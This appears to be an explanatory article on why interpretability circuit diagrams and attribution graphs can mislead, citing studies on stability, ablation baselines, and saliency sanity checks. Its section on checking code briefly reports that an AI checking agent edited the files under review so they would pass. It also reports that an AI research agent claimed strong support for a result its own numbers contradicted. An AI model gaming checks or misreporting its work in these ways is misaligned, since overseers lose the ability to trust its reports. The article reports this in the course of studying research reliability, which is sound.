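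Most of the evidence comes from circuits that describe a behaviour across many prompts, often with whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes. An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it has no sample of prompts to vary, but it depends on other choices, such as the transcoder. The numbers below may therefore not apply to attribution graphs.

### The example prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They made 100 new versions of each dataset by drawing prompts from it at random with replacement, and searched for the circuit on each version using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56.

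| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Completing a year with a later one | Not given | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an average overlap of at least 0.8 to be called stable. Only one of these eight results meets that threshold.

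Circuits were more stable when the researchers generated fresh datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than when they redrew the datasets, which they take as a sign that the general mechanism holds when the wording changes. But the circuits also differed in quality. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from redrawn datasets disagreed with the full model on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for those from fresh datasets. The gap in stability may therefore have more than one cause.

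Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When the researchers patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its average. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the average. Selecting edges then turns small differences in score into large differences between circuits. If two edges have average scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and the cut-off is 0.50, a slightly different sample could reverse their order and replace one with the other. The Jaccard index counts such a borderline edge as much as the strongest one, so circuits with a low overlap may still share their strongest edges.

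### The baseline for removed parts

To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with a baseline value, and their choice of baseline can change whether the circuit looks complete. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 5 logits, of which the circuit supplies 3 and a part outside it supplies 2 on every prompt. Setting the outside part to zero leaves only 3 of the 5 logits, so the circuit looks incomplete, while setting it to its average keeps all 5 and makes the circuit look complete.

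Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform.

One later response has been to report several scores for each circuit. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that scores each circuit in up to six ways. For one score, the library gives the parts outside the circuit their values from a second prompt. For another, it removes those parts, for example by setting them to zero. On indirect object identification, a circuit in Gemma-2-2B scored 1.00 on the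 first and 0.24 on the second. A circuit in Phi-2, found by the same method, scored 0.98 and 1.00.

The two scores can even have opposite signs. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. When everything outside the circuit took its values from the second prompt, the circuit preserved 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. When everything outside was set to zero, the model leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than it normally does with harmless ones, for a score of −2.61. Software that raised negative scores to zero would have hidden this reversal. The reversal doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong, because setting so much of a model to zero may disrupt it in ways that no ordinary prompt would.

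Reporting both scores shows the disagreement but doesn't settle which baseline is right, which may depend on the purpose. In one experiment, Seth and colleagues used ten scoring methods to choose which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove. Methods with higher second-prompt scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This was one model on one task, but it is a reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as a general sign of quality.

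### The discovery algorithm

Seth and colleagues also ran six discovery algorithms on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had identified 15 attention heads for this task, so the table shows how many of those heads were among each algorithm's top 15 parts.

| Algorithm | Score with second-prompt values | Score with zeros | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
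| The same with integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| The same with an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC (removes edges one by one) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit (learns which parts to keep) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T (tracks relevant parts of activations) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T scored well with both baselines but found none of the known heads. This doesn't show that CD-T was wrong, because 12 of its top 15 parts were MLPs, which the list of known heads leaves out. Two researchers could therefore each report a faithful circuit and draw almost entirely different parts. ACDC scored low partly because the test forced every algorithm to produce a circuit of the same size.

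Settings within one family of algorithms can matter just as much. Méloux and colleagues compared two circuits that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for completing a year with a later one. Summing the scores across prompts and using average values as the baseline gave a circuit with 28 edges. Taking the median score and using values from a second prompt as the baseline gave one with 10. The circuits shared only 3 edges, an overlap of 0.086, although their sizes allowed an overlap of up to 10/28, or 0.36. Yet they disagreed with the full model on nearly the same share of examples, 19% and 20%.

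A similar comparison on indirect object identification gave an overlap of 0.071. This is weaker evidence, because both circuits disagreed with the full model on most examples and so neither accounted well for its behaviour.

Researchers can add random noise to the token vectors instead of writing a second prompt, but the circuit they find then depends partly on the strength of the noise. When Méloux and colleagues varied the amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, the selected parts changed, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2.

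### Random seeds and circuit size

A random seed is the number software uses to generate its random choices. In CircuitKIT's stability test, the seed determines which prompts the software samples, so changing it is another way of changing the data. Seth and colleagues used three seeds on six models and two tasks, and the average overlaps ranged from 0.80 to 0.92.

These results look much better than those of Méloux and colleagues. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap was 0.83 for CircuitKIT and 0.39 for Méloux and colleagues. But the CircuitKIT circuits kept about 70% of the model's heads and MLPs, while the other study selected small sets of edges.

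Large circuits overlap even by chance. If two researchers each chose 70% of the parts at random, about 49% (0.7 × 0.7) would be in both circuits and 91% in at least one, so the expected overlap would be about 0.49/0.91, or 0.54. The CircuitKIT results are still well above chance, but an overlap of 0.83 means less for circuits this large than for circuits of 20 edges.

Attribution graphs involve another seed, the one used to train the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder features vary between training runs, so two researchers could train transcoders in the same way and still have different nodes available.

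### Heads, neurons or features

Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits can be about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, so researchers can avoid this problem by using neurons. Neurons are part of the model, so two researchers who study the same model start with the same nodes. However, because neurons can be polysemantic, a neuron circuit may be harder to read than a feature circuit of the same size.

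A neuron circuit and a feature circuit of equal size may also describe different steps. A circuit of 200 neurons and one of 200 features have no nodes in common, so their Jaccard index is 0 even if they describe the same computation. A researcher could instead compare the two circuits' predictions for an intervention that both can represent, such as replacing a word in the prompt.

The word "neuron" can refer to different units. Arora and colleagues measured the units inside the MLP. By default, CircuitKIT instead treats each entry of the MLP's input and output vectors as a neuron. A researcher has to change this setting to study the same units as Arora and colleagues.

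Using finer units can also change a circuit's faithfulness score. Seth and colleagues found circuits for indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, once with heads and MLPs and once with individual units, keeping about 70% of the units each time. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the score for ordinary edge attribution patching fell from 0.22 for heads and MLPs to −0.35 for individual units. With integrated gradients, it fell only from 0.35 to 0.24.

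### Drawing the disagreement

A single circuit diagram doesn't show how much the circuit would change on another run. CircuitKIT can display circuits from different seeds, algorithms or tasks side by side. It also draws stability heatmaps and charts of how closely the scores from different runs agree. The two kinds of chart can lead to different conclusions. If two runs rank the edges in nearly the same order but disagree about those near the cut-off, their scores will correlate strongly even though the circuits overlap less. Moving the cut-off won't resolve the disagreement between circuits if their scores hardly correlate.

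Méloux and colleagues compared 125 circuits in GPT-2 small, all for the task of completing a year. They drew a heatmap of the overlap between every pair and also plotted the circuits as points, with similar ones close together. No method consistently produced a tight cluster.

Another option is to combine the runs in one diagram and make each edge darker the more often it appears. For the two circuits of 10 edges, the 6 shared edges would be fully dark and the other 8 half as dark. Méloux and colleagues published the numbers for such a diagram, from 330 circuits with varied settings. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges, of which 464 appeared at least once and 94 in at least 30% of the circuits. The table lists some of the most frequent edges, with layers numbered from 0.

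| Edge | Share of circuits |
|---|---|
| MLP 10 to the logits | 91.5% |
| MLP 9 to MLP 10 | 89.1% |
| Head 9 in layer 9 to the logits | 83.9% |
| MLP 3 to MLP 4 | 83.0% |
| Head 3 in layer 8 to the query of head 9 in layer 9 | 79.7% |
| MLP 8 to the logits | 64.8% |
| Token vectors to MLP 0 | 54.8% |

In the full list, only the first four edges appear in more than 80% of the circuits, although the text of the paper says seven do. These four are the safest edges to draw, but a high share doesn't prove that an edge is real, because related methods can make the same mistake. The shares also depend on which settings the researcher included. If half the runs find one route and half find another, the combined picture shows a circuit with both routes, which no single run found.

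### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the examples. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 smaller datasets by deleting each example with probability *p*.
2. Find a circuit on each one.
3. Keep a part if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the circuits, such as 95%.
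4. Reject a part if it is absent from more than that share.
5. Abstain on every other part, which also leaves it out of the drawing.

The guarantee covers up to *r* edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

An edited example has no effect on a smaller dataset from which it has been deleted. A smaller dataset is missing all *r* edited examples with probability pʳ, so the edits can change a part's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A part whose share starts above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving this inequality for *r* gives the formula.

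For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues mainly used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. One edit can then change a part's share of the votes by at most 40 percentage points, so a part with 96% would still have at least 56%. It would keep its majority but might fall below the 95% threshold, and a new run would then abstain and leave it out of the drawn circuit. The researchers' proof shows only that the majority cannot flip, although they word their theorem as if the certified decision itself could not change.

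The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of samples. It doesn't cover changes to the discovery algorithm or baseline, and a stable circuit can still be a wrong explanation.

Certified circuits are smaller than ordinary ones because the method drops every part where the votes are split. The table compares circuits for the three language tasks on GPT-2 small, each at the size where it was most accurate. All of these circuits gave the right answer on every test prompt.

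| Task | Edges in ordinary circuit | Edges in certified circuit | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 30% | 12.9% | 9 |
| A harder version of the same task | 20% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 4% | 1% | 50 |

Even 1% of the edges is about 325, far too many to read without further pruning. Covering 50 edits also required deleting each example with probability 0.99, which left, on average, only one of a dataset's 100 prompts in each smaller dataset.

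On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits for the classifier ResNet-101 kept 34% of its channels and were 95% accurate, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and were 83% accurate. These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile class.

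The main drawback of a stronger guarantee is that it leaves more parts undecided. With 50 images per class, the method left as many as 50–75% of parts undecided when it had to cover more than about three edits, and accuracy fell sharply. With 500 images, it left fewer than 30% undecided even when it covered 11 edits. For image classifiers, the stronger guarantee adds little computing time (2.4 seconds per class instead of 1.0) because the software calculates each image's scores only once.

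Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds, and the average overlap was 0.97. Only the random deletions changed between runs, so this shows that 1,000 samples are enough. It doesn't show whether new photographs would give the same circuit, because the images stayed the same.

### Does a behaviour have one correct circuit?

More data can reduce the noise in a circuit search, but several circuits may still pass every test equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined it in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

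"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 possible explanations that assigned logical operations such as AND and OR to its neurons. Circuits with any difference in edges were counted separately, so some of the 85 may differ only in a connection that hardly matters.

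The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose values matched the intermediate steps. One way to compute XOR, for example, is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "1 and 0" and "0 and 1". A match counted only if intervening on the neurons changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

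Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explained circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Some of this variety is harmless if the goal is only to predict or control the output. Méloux and colleagues compare it to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions. The variety matters more to someone who wants to know which steps the network takes, because a circuit that can produce the output alone may not be the one the intact network uses. If a network contains two copies of a calculation, either copy passes the test alone, and a diagram of one would leave out the other.

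Nobody can check every circuit in a language model this way. Méloux and colleagues' largest network distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and they could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that large models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

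## How do people read too much into these pictures?

People read too much into flow pictures when they treat a plausible picture as proof, a label as a feature's full meaning, an association as a cause, or a few chosen examples as typical. They can make these mistakes even if every number in the picture is correct. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers and ordinary charts, so it is a better guide to which mistakes people can make with attribution graphs than to how often they make them.

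### Pictures that survive random weights

Saliency maps shade the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each step. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change as the trained weights are replaced.

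Maps made from plain gradients changed when layers of the network were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives at each ReLU on the backward pass, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Someone who sees a bird's outline in one of these maps may conclude that the network recognises birds by their shape, but Guided Backpropagation draws nearly the same outline for a network that recognises nothing.

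The result for gradient times input and integrated gradients was less obvious. The bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. The correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost immediately when the researchers took account of sign, and stayed much higher when they ignored it. A picture with four pixels shows how this can happen:

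| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative in the trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Score in the trained network | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Derivative in the random network | −1 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Score in the random network | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

Both maps shade pixels 3 and 4, because a pixel with a value of 0 scores 0 whatever its derivative is. Most of the shape that a viewer finds convincing therefore comes from the image itself.

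An edge in an attribution graph is also an activation multiplied by a derivative, and inactive features don't appear. Before pruning, a graph for a prompt about Dallas will therefore contain many features related to Dallas, whether or not the model uses them to answer. Finding sensible features in a graph is weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses them.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks could memorise the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient times input and integrated gradients still produced maps in which the digit was clearly visible. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for real explanations.

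People can also read too much into a passed test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same check on a transformer that classifies images. The maps changed a lot when the weights were randomised, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass.

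### Labels from a few examples

People usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that these texts can suggest a clear label that fails on other data. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and listed the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer.

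On the question site Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one collection of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have labelled the neuron with confidence, and the other two would have contradicted that label.

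Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or came from the top of a ranking. Some rankings used a random direction, an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

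Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a random direction in BERT's activation space was as easy to label as a neuron, so a clear pattern in the top examples doesn't show that the network uses that unit to represent the concept. They attribute these misleading patterns partly to human error in looking for patterns and partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each of the four collections of sentences also occupies its own region, so the pattern changes with the collection. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four.

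These results come from the last layer of one model, with only an informal look at two earlier layers. Transcoder features may be easier to label correctly, because training makes each one active on few tokens. The interface that Ameisen and colleagues use shows a range of datasets and weaker activations, which should also expose some false labels.

Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features for addition when they relied on example texts. They confused a feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for sums ending in 5, and they had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or those inputs were just common in the dataset. Suppose a feature responds equally to every four-digit number ending in 5, and 90% of such numbers in the dataset are years. Ten random examples would all be years about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a reader who saw only years would probably label the feature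 "years ending in 5".

They also suspect that broad labels hide differences between features. For example, features labelled "unknown entity" or "harmful request" may do different jobs at different depths in the network. A diagram that puts them in one box would make the process look simpler than it is.

### Seeing causes in charts

Students who often eat breakfast tend to have better grades, but this doesn't show that breakfast improves grades. A stable home, for example, could lead to both. *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a chart's design makes people more likely to see a cause.

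Researchers generated 100 data points with a correlation of 0.6 and presented them as a bar chart, a line graph, a scatter plot or a written description. They labelled the same data with four different pairs of variables, ranging from smoking and lung cancer to the use of Internet Explorer and the US murder rate. In the first experiment, 136 people each saw all four formats, with a different pair of variables in each. They rated separately how much they agreed that the variables were correlated and that one caused the other.

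Participants agreed strongly with the statement about correlation, which was right, but many also agreed with the causal one, which the data could not establish. Causal ratings were highest for bar charts and written descriptions and lower for scatter plots. Two further experiments found that charts that combined the data into fewer groups tended to look more causal. (The paper's abstract and introduction disagree about whether dots strengthen or weaken the impression, so the result about grouping is safer.)

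*Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) points out that the illusion appeared with every type of chart, so designers can't remove it just by choosing a different one. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) also describes two online studies with 56 pairs of concepts. People assumed that some of the concepts caused others before they saw any data, and these assumptions affected how they interpreted the charts and how confident they were.

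The same tendencies could affect how people read flow pictures, although these studies did not test such pictures. An arrow suggests a cause even when its number measures only attention or the similarity of two vectors. If grouping has the same effect as in bar charts, a diagram of a few supernodes will look more causal than the full graph, even though it contains less information. A route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" matches how a person would answer, so readers may question it less than a strange route with the same edge weights.

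The edges of an attribution graph represent causal effects in the replacement model, but readers may mistakenly assume that the original model has the same effects.

### When the examples are the best ones

Published pictures are often a small selection. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes a method that finds many circuits for one image, each meant to represent a different visual concept. The method found 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard, and the paper shows three of them, labelled as sky, flags and a clock. For a photograph of a window screen, it shows three of 11. These six are easy to understand, but readers can't tell whether the other 22 are.

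A researcher working with an attribution graph chooses the prompt, the paths to follow, the groups of nodes, and often the layers where an intervention has the greatest effect. Suppose one team finds a clear explanation for 10 of 40 prompts and another for 38 of 40. If each publishes its three best graphs, the two papers will look equally successful. Readers therefore need Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that they gained a satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts in order to interpret their examples.

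Publishing random examples beside the chosen ones can reduce this problem, because readers can then compare the featured cases with more ordinary ones. Ameisen and colleagues show 50 randomly selected features from various layers of each model, and they link to graphs that score especially low on their measures as well as graphs that score high.

### Does a picture help people predict the model?

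People can find a picture helpful without understanding the model any better. In a study published in 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two tools that chart how inputs affect a model's predictions, and surveyed 197. Participants tended to trust the tools too much and to misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Kwon and colleagues asked 33 people about their circuit diagrams, which are Sankey diagrams with example images at each node. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average ratings were 3.65 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for the diversity of concepts, and 4.45 for how well a circuit represented several images together. More than 90% of participants thought the connections were appropriate, and 70% thought the method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC, an earlier method.

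The way the method selects connections makes this approval less informative. It keeps a connection only if turning off the first neuron greatly weakens the second and the images that most activate the two neurons overlap more than average. Kwon and colleagues added the second rule because some strong connections joined neurons that seemed unrelated. Participants therefore judged connections that had already been selected partly because their neurons looked related. They also saw no connections in which one neuron suppressed another, because the method discards them.

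A separate experiment gives better evidence that the circuits affect the network's output. Turning off their neurons lowered the logit by an average of 8.6 across four image classifiers, compared with about 2.4 for the same number of random neurons. But nobody read the diagrams in this experiment, and neither it nor the ratings measured whether seeing a diagram helps a person predict the classifier's behaviour.

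A study could test whether people read too much into attribution graphs. One group would see a prompt, the model's answer and the graph, a second would see only the prompt and answer, and a third could see a plausible graph with the wrong edges. Each group would then predict how the answer changes when the researcher edits a word or suppresses a feature. Comparing the first two groups' predictions would measure how much the graph helps people understand the model. If the third group were as confident as the first but made worse predictions, that would indicate over-trust.

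### The researchers' reply

Researchers who publish these pictures can reply that they never presented them as proof. Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as hypotheses that need testing in the original model, and call their own validation "very coarse". They also published cases where the method failed, including the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the multiple-choice question and the scrambled request for a password-stealing macro. They say that even their successful cases are simplified and reflect only a partial understanding.

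*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that critics should judge the field claim by claim instead of dismissing it. That is a sensible way to treat a graph too, because an experiment may firmly support one connection even if the rest of the diagram is doubtful.

This reply answers the charge that researchers hide the weaknesses of their methods, but someone who sees only the diagram in a talk or summary may not see the warnings. Studying the diagram closely can't replace them, because a saliency map from a random network can look as convincing as one from a trained network.

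### Checking the code behind the claims

A paper's text and figures can also hide problems in the experiments. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 interpretability projects by examining and running their code. An AI agent had produced 20 of the projects, ten replicating earlier research and ten answering open questions, and human researchers had produced the rest. The team built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to check whether each project's conclusions matched its results, whether its results could be reproduced, and whether they held for other models or data.

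More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. In one replication, on the circuit for indirect object identification, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit it found achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion. In another project, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.

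The human projects had problems too. One paper reported experiments whose code was not released, and another project included a notebook file that would not open. These faults make the work harder to verify but don't show that its conclusions are false.

The headline percentages may make the research look worse than it is. A project counted towards them if it failed a single check in any of MechEvalAgent's three runs, and the checks ranged from minor matters such as repeated code to serious ones such as unsupported conclusions. An AI agent produced two thirds of the projects, and the human ones were about topics such as editing facts in a model, not attribution graphs.

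The comparison with human reviewers is also limited, because the reviewers were three of the paper's authors and only one of them checked each project. They found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others. Its agreement with the reviewers was above 80%, compared with an average of about 45% for versions that could not run the code. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

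### What to publish with a graph

Barez and colleagues describe a wider call for interpretability claims that other researchers can reproduce and prove wrong. For flow pictures, several additions would make misreadings less likely:

| What to publish | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| The share of influence from error nodes, and the pruning thresholds | Taking the visible part as the whole computation |
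| The sign of every edge | Taking a thick line as support for the answer |
| The same picture for a model with random weights | Taking a plausible picture as proof |
| Example texts from several sources, including weak activations | Taking a label as the feature's full meaning |
| What the edge weights measure, and which edges an intervention has tested | Taking an association as a cause |
| The number of prompts tried, with some of the failures | Taking chosen examples as typical |
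| The prediction written before each intervention | Fitting the explanation to the result |
| Code that reproduces the figure and the tests | Relying on the written account alone |

A random-weight control is harder to make for an attribution graph than for a saliency map. The original transcoder would probably reproduce a random model badly and fill the graph with error nodes, so the researcher would need to train a new one. The comparison should also keep the signs of the edges, since the unsigned saliency maps still resembled the originals with random weights. An easier control is to repeat the intervention with random features from the same layers, as Birardi and Paulo did. This tests whether the chosen features matter more than others, but not whether the drawing method would produce an equally convincing graph for an untrained model.

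Predictions should be specific enough to fail. Suppose a researcher believed that suppressing the 9 in 36+59 makes the model double the remaining last digit. The researcher would have had to write down 92 before the intervention, and the model's answer of 91 would have counted against the idea. The researcher should also write down the intervention's strength and the layers it will cover beforehand, because choosing them afterwards makes it easier to find a result that fits.
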